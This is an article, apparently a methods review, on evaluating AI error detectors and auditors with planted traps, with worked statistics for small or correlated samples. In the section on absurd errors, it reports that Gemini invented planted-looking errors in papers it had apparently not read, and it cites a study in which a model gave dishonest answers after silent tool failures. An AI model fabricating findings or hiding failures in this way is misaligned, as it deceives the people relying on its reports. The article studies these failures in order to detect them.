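In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) found the same weakness in a detector that compares answers with their source documents, partly by embedding distance. Sinha set the threshold for each set of answers so that the detector caught about 95% of the false ones. The detector flagged none of the correct answers when the false ones came from other questions, but it flagged 88% of them when the false ones were errors that six language models had made in answering questions, summarising texts and describing data.

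The same weakness produced false alarms in Sinha's study and missed fabrications in Alimoğlu's because they set the threshold differently. Sinha made it strict enough to catch the subtle errors, but it also flagged most correct answers. Alimoğlu kept the threshold that suited the easy fabrications, so the subtle ones passed.

A language-model judge did better because it could compare the claims in the texts. On another set of answers, GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct ones. Sinha estimates that the embedding detector would wrongly flag about 78% of the correct ones at the same detection rate.

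### Absurd errors that nobody had planted

Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted 450 errors in 150 published papers on supply chain management and medicine. Each paper had three errors: a misspelling (such as "efficency"), a reversed claim (such as "deteriorations" in place of "improvements") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). The researchers gave Gemini 3.0 Pro links to 60 of the papers, chosen at random, and told it to find the planted errors.

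| Papers per request | Requests | Planted errors found |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 3 | 1 | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| 7 | 1 | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| 8 | 6 | 4 of 144 (3%) |

Parekh and colleagues write that detection was adequate for one to ten documents and collapsed at 48. But the 48 were split across six requests, none with more than eight papers. That is only one more than in the request where the model found 71% of the errors, so the number of papers alone probably doesn't explain the collapse.

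In the requests with up to seven papers, the model found nine of the 12 absurd phrases, six of the 12 reversed claims and six of the 12 misspellings. In the requests with eight papers, it found two of 48 absurd phrases, two of 48 reversed claims and no misspellings.

The paper concludes that the model most often misses the most plausible errors. This is believable, since blatant errors were also the easiest to catch in the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues. But a difference of three errors out of 12 could easily be due to chance. "Dolphin choir" also accounted for 37 of the 60 absurd phrases, so a model that detected it in one paper could search for it in the others.

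Given eight papers, the model never reported that it couldn't process them. It returned tidy tables of errors with page numbers, supposed original wording and explanations. The errors included "telepathic squirrel", "quantum-powered toaster" and "pogo stick equation", none of which appeared in any of the papers. The model was looking for planted absurdities, so it could produce the expected kind of findings without reading anything. It hardly ever reported "dolphin choir", which was a real planted error. In one case it reported "disco dance" where the researchers had planted "volcano dance", which suggests that it had processed at least part of that paper.

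One possible cause is that the model failed to download the papers and received no error message. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish this from the model having too much text to handle. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studied such failures directly, using 688 questions whose answers were available only from a tool that never supplied them. When the tool returned an error, Gemini 2.5 Flash always reported the failure honestly. When the tool indicated success but returned unusable data, the model gave a dishonest answer in up to 45% of cases, depending on what was wrong with the data.

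The 45% rate is for data in which a placeholder had replaced the value. Responses that only repeated the placeholder as the answer also counted as dishonest. The rate was 8% for empty results, which are more like a paper that fails to load. Silent failures can therefore lead a model to invent content, but that doesn't prove they caused the telepathic squirrel.

The amount of text seems a less likely cause, at least for recent models. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) describes a test in which financial experts planted contradictions in documents with a median length of about 60 pages. A quarter were around 130 pages or longer, about the length of eight 16-page papers. GPT-5.5 found 76% of the contradictions on average and 60% in bond disclosures, which were among the longer documents. A direct test would give Gemini the same eight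 papers twice, once as links and once as pasted text.

Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before answering. This cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. An auditing pipeline could require the same statement for each paper, though nobody has tested whether this would prevent invented errors.

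### Matching every finding to the text

When an auditor reports a wrong phrase, a program can search the document for that phrase and reject the finding if it isn't there, as Parekh and colleagues recommend. This search would have removed the toaster and squirrel findings without any judgement about their content.

Without this step, a tester who recorded only whether the model reported a problem in each paper would have counted the invented errors as catches. All 60 papers contained planted errors, so the test had no clean controls to expose the mistake.

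The search has to allow for changes in spacing and hyphenation caused by PDF text extraction, but it shouldn't accept "disco dance" as a match for "volcano dance". It should also check the location. The absurd phrases made invented reports easy to recognise, but if the model falsely reports that "robust" has become "fragile", the word "fragile" may well occur elsewhere in the paper.

Even an exact match doesn't show that the auditor's criticism is correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked models to support every claim in a medical answer with an exact quotation from a guideline. Claude Opus 5 gave genuine quotations for 98% of its claims, but these fully supported only 37% of the claims. Most of the others had partial support. An auditor can also quote a real sentence and misunderstand it, so a person or a second model still has to assess the criticism.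 Nor can the search confirm a report that something is missing, such as the text Litvak deleted from papers.

Some findings match the text but none of the planted errors. Gemini reported six unplanted errors in one supply chain paper, and the researchers didn't determine whether they were real. They may have been, since experts who reviewed such findings from GPT-5 for Kensho judged more than half to be real inconsistencies.

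### Why the two tests need different remedies

The check in Alimoğlu's test detected the copied answers because they were off topic, and embedding distance mainly measures topic. A realistic fabrication would answer the right question falsely, so it wouldn't have this difference. Testers can look for this problem before they run the check by measuring how far the traps are from honest outputs. Here the median distance was 0.967 for the copied answers and 0.088 for honest ones, which would have warned testers that almost any threshold would separate the two.

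The absurd phrases planted by Parekh and colleagues had a style that the auditor could imitate. An auditor that writes a list of errors can produce one that looks right without having found anything, a mistake that a program that only accepts or rejects a record can't make. More plausible traps wouldn't have prevented this and would have made the invented findings harder to recognise. Matching findings to the text wouldn't have helped with the reversed battles, because the distance check had accepted that answer and reported no error to match.

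## What a detection rate does and does not show

Even if every trap looked exactly like a natural error, a detection rate would still be an estimate from a limited number of traps, in a mix that the testers chose. The rate alone doesn't give the probability that a flagged response is wrong, which depends on the false alarm rate and on how common errors are. Short formulas address each of these problems, and applying them makes some published results look weaker.

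### How much a small test can show

Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, tested a pipeline that answers questions about a video and cites a moment in it for every claim. To check a claim, a vision model describes the cited frame without seeing the claim. A small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another then compares the description with the claim. Five of the questions had a false premise, such as one about the colour of a car in an animated film that has no car. The answering model made 14 claims in reply to these five, and the pipeline flagged 11 of them (79%).

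A confidence interval gives the range of true detection rates that fit such a result. The Wilson interval works reasonably well with few traps. If p is the observed rate, n the number of traps and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

If a pipeline catches 11 of 14 claims planted as traps, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate is (0.923 ± 0.255) / 1.274, or about 52% to 92%. The pipeline might miss anywhere from 8% to nearly half of such claims.

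The interval accounts for chance but not for wrong labels. Kumar read the three unflagged claims and found them true. The model had been asked about a human character who isn't in the film, and it described a character peeking out from behind a rock, who does appear in the cited frame. If the 11 flagged claims were all false, the pipeline caught every false claim, and the paper's detection rate of 79% is too low.

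A perfect score needs a different calculation. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n traps is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for m:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a pipeline catches 11 of 11 traps, the upper limit on its miss rate is 24%. Nam and colleagues' rule-based checks caught all 27 planted defects, which lowers the limit to about 10%. The same formula applies to false alarms. Kumar's pipeline flagged none of 19 claims made in reply to ordinary factual questions, so its false alarm rate on such claims could still be as high as about 15%. To show that a miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 traps, and the pipeline must catch them all.

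### Traps that count for less than one

These formulas assume that whether the pipeline catches one trap is independent of whether it catches the next. Kumar's 14 claims came from answers to five questions about one film, so they are hardly independent tests. Traps in the same response share its subject and style, so a checker that has trouble following the text may miss them all.

If each response contains k traps, and r is the correlation between the results for two traps in the same response, n traps carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

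n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten papers, and the best system caught 71 of the 100. If the errors are treated as independent, the interval for the detection rate is 61% to 79%. If results within the same paper had a correlation of only 0.1 (an invented value), the 100 errors would give as much information as about 53 independent ones (100/1.9), and the interval would widen to 58% to 81%. If the system always caught either all ten errors in a paper or none, the test would have only ten independent results.

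Testers rarely know the correlation, but they don't need it if they resample whole papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, did this for OpenAIReview, an open-source system that checks each passage of a paper against its neighbours and a running summary. They drew papers at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until they had as many as before, and then recalculated the detection rate. They repeated this 5,000 times and took the range that covered the middle 95% of the results. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview caught 71.6% of the planted errors in 24 papers, with an interval of 65.6% to 76.9%. The method needs a fair number of papers; resampling Kumar's claims, for example, could not show how much the detection rate varies from one film to another.

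Traps from one source raise a similar problem. The 50 invented promises in Mohammadi's customer-support records used only four different sentences, so they were closer to four traps than to 50. If one model wrote all the traps, adding more of them narrows the interval around the detection rate only for that model's kind of error.

Rerunning a checker on the same trap measures how consistent the checker is but adds no new trap. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared code-review systems on eight cases with planted defects, with three runs per case. A pipeline that reviewed the code twice found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, and a version that reviewed it once found it in 14. Fisher's exact test, which treats the 24 runs as independent, gives p = 0.017, which many papers would report as a significant improvement.

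But in 21 of the 32 combinations of case and system, the three runs had all succeeded or all failed. Kwon therefore compared the systems case by case. The two-pass version did better on five cases, worse on none and equally well on three. If the two versions were equally good, the probability that all five differences would favour the same version is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. A significant result would have required differences on at least six cases, all favouring the same version, and further runs on the same eight cases would not have helped much. Chance differences between runs were also large. Two of Kwon's pipelines gave the models identical instructions in the first round, but one found the defect in 15 of 24 runs in that round and the other in 20. However, Kwon did not confirm that the model version and settings had stayed the same.

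Votes from several judges can create the same false precision. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten language-model judges compare pairs of answers. In samples of 100 pairs, counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each pair was counted once.

### Comparing two checkers on the same traps

Two separate confidence intervals are a poor way to compare checkers that saw the same traps, because they ignore which traps each one caught. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, provides the necessary counts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and five errors were planted in each, one of each of five types. Song then compared a review by the same model in a fresh session with a review by GPT-5.4:

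| | GPT-5.4 caught | GPT-5.4 missed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude caught | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

McNemar's test, which Naboulsi used to compare a citation checker with accepting everything, considers only the 50 errors that one reviewer caught and the other missed. If b and c are the two counts, the statistic is:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

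The test statistic here is (8 − 1)²/50, or 0.98, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.32, so GPT-5.4's lead of eight caught errors could easily be due to chance. But suppose GPT-5.4 had caught all 56 of the errors Claude caught and eight more. The totals would be the same, but all eight disagreements would favour GPT-5.4, and the exact p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008.

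McNemar's test suits two checkers that each give a yes-or-no result on the same traps. If the checkers are given different traps, there are no pairs to compare. If the traps come in groups, as Song's do, the test exaggerates the evidence, and the comparison should use one result per document. Song does this when comparing the reviewers' overall scores and finds no significant difference between these two reviewers. Zubeldia and colleagues instead resample whole papers and compare both systems on each new sample, so that an unusually hard paper affects both. Testers should compare false alarms in the same way.

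### When the test has a different mix of errors

An overall detection rate is an average over types of error, weighted by how often each type occurs in the test. To estimate the rate in use, testers can replace those weights with the natural shares:

overall rate = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

where d is the detection rate for a type and w is its share of natural errors. Suppose a pipeline catches 100% of wrong dates, 80% of wrong names and 30% of missing warnings. If the test has equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 70%. If natural errors are 10% dates, 20% names and 70% missing warnings, it is 10 + 16 + 21, or 47%.

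Differences of this size occur in real tests. *FinVerBench* (2026) planted errors in financial statements and checked the statements with fixed rules based on 15 accounting relationships. At their strictest setting, the rules caught 52.8% of the errors. They caught every error that broke a link between two statements, because they checked those links explicitly. They caught only 32% of errors in magnitude, 31% of arithmetic errors and 14.2% of errors in year-to-year comparisons. If half of natural errors were in year-to-year comparisons and the other three types were equally common, the rules would catch about 34% of natural errors.

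The mix can also change which checker looks better. OpenAIReview caught more planted errors than a single prompt to GPT-5.5 in seven of the eight fields that Nguyen and colleagues tested. In the eighth, mathematics, the single prompt caught 79.3% and OpenAIReview 62.1%. With only three papers per field, this reversal might not replicate, but it is reason enough for a mathematics journal not to rely on the overall ranking.

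Reweighting makes the estimate less precise if the most common natural errors are rare in the test. With 20 traps of each type in the invented example, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points for the original 70% and about 14 for the reweighted 47%, because the reweighted figure depends mostly on the 20 missing warnings. Planting more traps of the types that matter most in use therefore helps.

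Testers still have to estimate the natural mix of errors. Litvak suggests working backwards from what reviewers find in ordinary papers. If reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors of one type, testers would assume that ordinary papers contain ten times as many errors of that type as reviewers report. In the invented example, if a pipeline finds 10 wrong dates, 16 wrong names and 21 missing warnings in ordinary responses, those responses probably contain 10, 20 and 70 of them. This is Mills's estimate applied to each type separately, and it also requires planted and natural errors of the same type to be equally hard to find. Litvak acknowledges that the method fails for a type that reviewers never catch, because multiplying a count of zero still gives zero.

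### When errors are rare

A user who receives a flag wants to know whether the response is really wrong. Let D be the detection rate, F the false alarm rate and e the share of responses that contain an error, also called the prevalence. Then:

share of flags that are correct = D × e / (D × e + F × (1 − e))

With a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, about 95% of flagged responses are bad when half of all responses are bad (0.45/0.475). When only 2% of all responses are bad, that share falls to about 27% (0.018/0.067). Of 1,000 responses in the second case, 20 are bad and the pipeline flags 18 of them, but it also flags 49 of the 980 good ones.

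A test usually contains as many responses with traps as clean controls, so the share of its flags that are correct is a poor guide to ordinary use. The false alarm rate matters most when errors are rare, yet many tests measure it on only a few controls. If a pipeline flags five of 100 controls, its false alarm rate is 5%, with a Wilson interval of roughly 2% to 11%. If 2% of responses are bad, the share of flags that are correct could then be anywhere from about 14% to 45%, even if the detection rate were known exactly.

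Accepted answers can also look good because most of the model's answers were right to begin with. Venkat and Anjali tested a rule that decides whether to show, mark or withhold a model's answers about databases. On one benchmark, 95.7% of the answers it showed without a warning were right. But 92.6% of all the model's answers were right, so showing every answer would have done nearly as well by this measure. The rule withheld 8.8% of the correct answers on that benchmark, compared with 49% under an earlier version of its score.

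The rates also allow a rough estimate of how many responses are bad. A textbook chapter on attacks against language models, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, gives the expected share of flagged responses as D × e + F × (1 − e). Rearranging this gives:

e = (share flagged − F) / (D − F)

If the pipeline flags 6.7% of responses, the estimated error rate is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. But if the false alarm rate is actually 6% instead of 5%, the estimate falls to 0.8%. When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms, so a small mistake in the false alarm rate changes the estimate greatly.

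Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of responses, and a pipeline catches 90% of those responses. Suppose the pipeline also wrongly flags 5% of the first model's good responses and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second model writes in an unusual style. It will then flag 13.5% of the first model's responses and 22.5% of the second's, so the second model will look much worse although the two are equally accurate. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore advises checking a judge's error rates separately for each model.

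### Stages that miss the same errors

If a pipeline rejects a response whenever any stage flags it, an error gets through only if every stage misses it. Two stages that each miss 20% of errors jointly miss 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%, if their misses are independent. If they miss exactly the same errors, they jointly miss 20%, and the second stage adds nothing. In general, with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation r between the misses:

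joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Song's counts fall between the extremes. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They actually shared 65 misses, which gives a correlation of 0.31. With this correlation, the two stages that each miss 20% would jointly miss about 9%, more than twice the 4% expected under independence.

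Together, Claude and GPT-5.4 caught 85 errors, or 56.7%, while two reviews by Claude caught 64, or 42.7%. The mixed pair may have done better because a different model is more useful than a second review by the same one, or because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Of the 145 errors for which Song had complete results, two reviews by GPT-5.4 caught 76 and the mixed pair caught 82, which is not a significant difference. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair raised the total by only two errors.

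Song's headline comparison uses a favourable run. Claude's fresh reviews caught 56 errors in that run, but 37 and 29 in the other two. Across the runs, the mixed pairs caught between 44.7% and 56.7%. The program that matched findings to planted errors also accepted any finding that named the right line, even if the criticism was wrong.

In the OpenAIReview test, six models used the same review system, and the gap from independence was much larger:

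| Model | Planted errors missed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.2% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 54.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 67.0% |
| All six, if independent | 0.7% |
| All six, observed | 16.7% |

If the six models' misses had been independent, together they would have caught more than 99% of the errors, because their miss rates multiply to 0.7%. They actually caught 83.3%. With independent misses, GPT-5.5 and Claude alone would have caught about 91%. The six models together still caught 11.7 percentage points more of the errors than GPT-5.5 did alone.

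This can happen even if the models share no particular weakness. If two reviewers always catch the easy half of the errors and each independently misses 40% of the hard half, each misses 20% overall. Both miss 16% of the hard errors, or 8% of all errors. The planted errors did vary in difficulty. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 85.2% of the flaws in experimental design but only 47.3% of the small changes to formulas and numbers.

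Some of the shared misses may also be faulty traps. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid, two not to be errors and five ambiguous. The seven doubtful traps make up 17.5% of the sample, close to the 16.7% of errors that every model missed. Anyone designing a better combination of reviewers should therefore read those missed errors first.

Judges that vote also make overlapping mistakes. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) applies the earlier formula for grouped traps to judges, with k as the number of judges and r as the average correlation between their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), that correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent.

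Rule-based stages can also miss the same errors if they rely on the same information. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes two checks on database queries, one before the query runs and one on its result. Both use the same written definitions of business terms, so a mistake in a definition can pass both. The checks rejected none of 140 correct queries, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed them during development were wrong.

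With natural errors, it is easy to underestimate how often every run misses the same error. In the cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues, one run flagged about 38% of the confirmed errors and three runs together flagged 71% to 80%, close to the 76% expected if the runs were independent. But the list of confirmed errors apparently came mainly from claims that at least one run had flagged. Errors that every run missed would be absent from it, which makes the runs look more independent than they are.

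### False alarms from extra stages

Every additional stage can also reject a good response. If k stages each have a false alarm rate of F and raise their false alarms independently, the combined rate is:

1 − (1 − F)ᵏ

If each stage wrongly flags 5% of good responses and the stages err independently, two stages together wrongly flag 9.75% and six wrongly flag 26.5%. If every stage wrongly flags the same responses, the combined rate stays at 5%.

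Suppose 2% of responses are bad, and each of two independent stages catches 80% of the bad responses and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. With one stage alone, 25% of flags are right. Rejecting a response when either stage flags it raises detection to 96%, but only 17% of rejections are right. Rejecting it only when both stages flag it makes 84% of rejections right but lowers detection to 64%. The better rule depends on whether a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary review.

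Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure how many false alarms pooling six models would add. On a separate set of conference papers, GPT-5.5 made about 19 comments per paper and the six models together made about 77, before merging duplicates. Users of a public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on another Claude model, voted on only 2.5% of its comments. A language model sorted the 283 negative votes by likely reason and attributed 109 to false alarms.

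Song's scoring counts a finding as false if it matches no planted error, even when it identifies a real error in the original text. In one tally of the reviews by GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models, 771 findings matched a planted error and 1,988 did not, so 28% counted as correct. Song did not check the unmatched findings by hand, but if a third of them were real errors, the correct share would be 52%.

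This matters even more if the scoring penalizes false positives heavily. In *SciReview*, a test in which scientists planted errors, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average. Its score fell to 10% under a rule that disqualified any review with a single false positive. Under such a rule, a reviewer could lose all credit for the planted errors it caught because it also found a genuine mistake that the testers had overlooked.

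Testers can avoid the problem by measuring the two rates on different material. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured detection only on planted errors, using 90 errors in 15 altered copies of papers. To find out how many flags were correct, people verified the 316 possible mistakes that the checker had reported in 60 published papers. Human verification gives the checker credit for real errors that nobody planted, but it takes far more work than automatic matching. The 90 planted errors also came from only five original papers, so the detection rate needs a confidence interval based on papers rather than individual errors.

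## How to design realistic traps

Statistical corrections can allow for a small sample or an unusual mix of errors. They can't show whether traps are as hard to catch as natural errors of the same type, which depends on how testers make them. Recent studies support a procedure with seven steps:

1. Collect natural errors and count how often each type occurs.
2. Make the smallest edit to a correct response that creates such an error.
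3. Repair the surrounding text so that it agrees with the edit.
4. Confirm that the result is wrong and that the mistake matters.
5. Test for insertion cues.
6. Grade the traps by difficulty.
7. Keep some traps hidden from the people who develop the pipeline.

### Natural errors and where they occur

Testers need a random sample of ordinary responses, including ones the pipeline accepted, because relying on its flags would show them only errors it can already catch. For each error they find, they should record its type, its location in the response and the evidence that it is wrong.

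Without such a record, testers can easily plant errors that don't occur in practice. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested language models that approve or reject the planned actions of customer-service agents. A fifth of the planted errors affected another customer, for example by cancelling a stranger's order. None of the 113 wrong actions that an agent produced by itself was of this type. About half had a wrong detail, and the rest were actions the customer hadn't requested. The main finding held when the researchers excluded the planted errors that affected other customers. The models still told good plans from bad ones best when they reviewed only one or two actions at a time.

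Matching the types of natural errors isn't enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) found this with small models that multiply four-digit numbers step by step. The researchers read the mistakes that such models made and wrote a program to plant similar ones, such as a forgotten carry or a wrong digit. To measure how well the program covered natural errors, they took 100 flawed solutions and ran the program 10,000 times on each step where the model had gone wrong. For 95% to 99% of the natural errors, depending on the model, at least one run reproduced the wrong step exactly.

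This measure is lenient, because an error that the program makes only once in 3,000 attempts would still have a 96% chance of appearing. But for 70% of the errors by one model, Qwen2.5, the program produced the exact wrong step in more than 15% of attempts.

The researchers then used solutions with planted errors to train models to announce and correct mistakes in their working. They tested these models on new planted errors and on natural errors from versions trained only on correct solutions. Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the planted multiplication errors but only 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 100% of the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones, and corrected 99% and 40% respectively. On small Sudoku puzzles, for which the researchers didn't measure coverage, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones.

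Wu, Kapur and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context in ways the planted ones did not. This may be partly because the program put errors in randomly chosen steps, whereas a model presumably makes more mistakes in steps that are hard for it, which may also be hard for a checker built on the same model. The coverage test couldn't reveal this difference because it ran the program only where a model had already made a mistake. The models were small and trained to correct themselves, so the results don't provide a correction factor for other pipelines, but they are still a good reason to plant traps in the kinds of places where natural errors occur.

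### Omissions as a separate type

A collection of natural errors can easily lack omissions, because a missing condition leaves no false sentence to mark. *Critical or Compliant?* planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in model-written explanations of moral judgements about pictured situations. It also classified the natural errors of six models and found that omissions were the most common type, at roughly 56% to 68%. The paper describes this as a share of all explanations, but it gives one of the six models, GPT-5.2, an overall error rate of 23%, so the figure is probably a share of the errors.

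Omissions were also the hardest type to catch. People flagged 39% of the explanations with a planted omission, 69% of those with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and 16% of the clean ones. The six models caught between 30% and 68% of the omissions and between 70% and 94% of the contradictions.

In a repeat test with five runs per item, a model identified all the contradictions, 96% of the invented details and 28% of the omissions. Its overall detection rate would be 75% if the three types were equally common, but 56% if omissions made up 60% of the errors and the other two types 20% each. Testers should therefore report the detection rate for omissions separately.

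Testers can plant an omission by deleting a condition, exception or step that the conclusion needs. One study acknowledges that its participants may have considered some of the missing steps too obvious to mention. A deletion should therefore count as a trap only if it could lead a reader who relies on the response to a wrong conclusion.

### Small edits and repaired text

An edit should change as little as possible, so that a checker can't detect it from a general drop in quality. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) used small edits to audit CoT-Pass@k, a measure that counts a mathematical solution as successful only if its answer is right and a language-model judge approves the reasoning. The audit started from 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese.

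In one version of each solution, a program changed a single number between 40% and 70% of the way through, so that a judge couldn't find the error by reading only the beginning or end. It skipped numbers that also appeared in the question or the final answer. To keep the new number close to the old one, the program added or subtracted 1 or 2, swapped two digits, or changed one digit.

In another version, the program changed only the final answer. In a repaired version, it replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number everywhere in the solution. The table shows the percentage of solutions that each judge accepted. R1-distill is the small model originally used with the measure.

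| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the middle | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Answer changed throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the middle of an argument had no measurable effect on acceptance, but Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps used the changed number. If later steps didn't use it, a judge might reasonably have treated the error as a slip that left the argument intact. The low detection rate is therefore weaker evidence of careless judging than it seems.

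Repairing the text made two of the judges more likely to accept a wrong answer, even though the calculation behind it no longer worked. R1-distill became less likely to accept it. An unrepaired trap mainly tests whether a checker notices that two parts of a response disagree, while a repaired one tests whether it checks the reasoning or the evidence. Both kinds of mistake can occur naturally, so it makes sense to plant both and score them separately.

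Repairs go too far if testers change the source along with the response, because then nothing remains that could show the claim to be false. Testers should decide in advance which evidence ought to expose the trap and leave that evidence unchanged.

### From a crude false claim to a plausible one

Suppose someone asks whether text-message reminders would help her 84-year-old mother stay out of hospital. The only source is an invented trial of 400 people aged 50 to 75 who had recently left hospital. Within 90 days, 12% of the people who received reminders had returned, compared with 18% of those who didn't receive them. A correct response reports that reminders cut returns by a third, from 18% to 12%, and warns that the trial included nobody over 75.

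| What the response claims | Stage that should catch it |
|---|---|
| Reminders cut returns from 18% to 1%, a fall of one third | Rule-based number check, because the source contains no figure of 1%. The sentence also contradicts itself. |
| Reminders cut returns from 18% to 1%, a fall of 94% | Rule-based number check. The sentence no longer contradicts itself. |
| Reminders cut returns by 18%, to 12% | Language-model judge. Both figures are in the source, but 18% is the rate in the other group, not the size of the fall. |
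| Reminders cut returns from 18% to 12%, a fall of one third, with no warning about age | A judge that sees the question and the source and looks for missing conditions, or a human reviewer |

The claim about a fall of 18% is more plausible than the first two because it misuses a genuine figure, and a simple search for the numbers wouldn't catch it. In the last version, every remaining statement about the trial is true, so a pipeline that splits the response into claims and checks each one against the source will find nothing false. If the pipeline accepts this response, a better judge at the same stage wouldn't help. It needs a stage that compares the whole response with the question.

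In *SciReview*, domain experts plant conceptual errors in research texts, and the rules exclude trivial lookup mistakes, unsupported falsehoods and anything that makes the text incoherent. These exclusions suit a test of scientific reviewers, who should be able to follow an argument. A test of a whole pipeline should include some lookup mistakes, in proportion to how often models make them, because the rule-based stages exist to catch them.

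### Checking that the trap is wrong and matters

The smallest possible edit isn't always a good trap. Changing 12% to 13% in the example would make the response wrong, but it would hardly affect anyone's decision. A number check should still catch it. A human reviewer who let it pass might have noticed it and decided it wasn't worth correcting.

When a response leads to an action, a program can check part of the trap's design. Han and colleagues tried every planted action on a copy of the agent's database and kept only those the system accepted, so a model couldn't reject one merely because it was malformed. All 200 planted actions in the retail test also changed the database differently from the correct action.

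People have to judge whether a trap in ordinary text was planted correctly. Testers could use the three questions from the review in *Critical or Compliant?*: whether the intended error is present, whether the edit created any other error, and whether the text still reads coherently. Two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of the edited explanations, found unintended errors in 3.3%, and considered 97.5% coherent. Most of the unintended errors were borderline omissions created by planting a contradiction, which would make it harder to measure separate rates for contradictions and omissions.

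*SciReview* also includes an expert-written explanation of why each planted error is wrong. These explanations help with scoring and expose weak traps early. If the person who planted an error can't explain what would go wrong for a reader who believed it, testers should discard the trap.

### Testing for insertion cues

Insertion cues, such as a change of style, give traps away and inflate the detection rate. When Wu, Kapur and colleagues asked language models to plant errors, their outputs often included an open admission of the mistake or contained an implausible one. In some versions, the program used by Taşaltı and colleagues deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the final answer back on a new line. Acceptance fell by 3 to 8 percentage points, but the break was visible and may have caused some of the fall.

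A confident tone can make traps harder to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people reported an error in 50% of cautiously worded explanations, which used words such as "might" or "possibly", and in 41% of confidently worded ones. If the model that plants the errors also makes the wording more confident, people may miss more traps for a reason unrelated to the errors.

One way to find cues is to withhold the evidence. In the reminders example, a checker given the response without the trial report can't determine whether the true figure was 12% or some other plausible number, so it should flag the trap and the clean control about equally often. If it flags the trap more often, the trap contains some other cue. This test works best with recent or invented sources, because a model may have learned the true figure for a famous trial in training.

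Testers can also train a simple program to tell traps from controls using only features such as length, punctuation and word choice. They should test it on documents it wasn't trained on. If it picks the edited version in each of 200 independent pairs, guessing would usually give between 86 and 114 correct answers. A score of 130 would be strong evidence that these features reveal which version was edited.

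If testers find a cue, they can also edit the controls. The same model could rewrite the sentence about reminders under similar instructions but keep it true. Both versions then contain rewritten text, but only one contains an error.

People can look for cues too, but their judgments of planted errors need to be compared with their judgments of real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) mixed 196 flawed programs by Claude Sonnet 4 with 205 by students. Two of the researchers assessed the programs without knowing their source and took 164 of the model's (83.7%) for student work. The paper concludes that the model's errors are indistinguishable from real ones, but it doesn't report how many of the students' programs the two researchers took for student work. If that figure was also about 84%, they couldn't tell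 the two groups apart, but if it was 99%, they often could.

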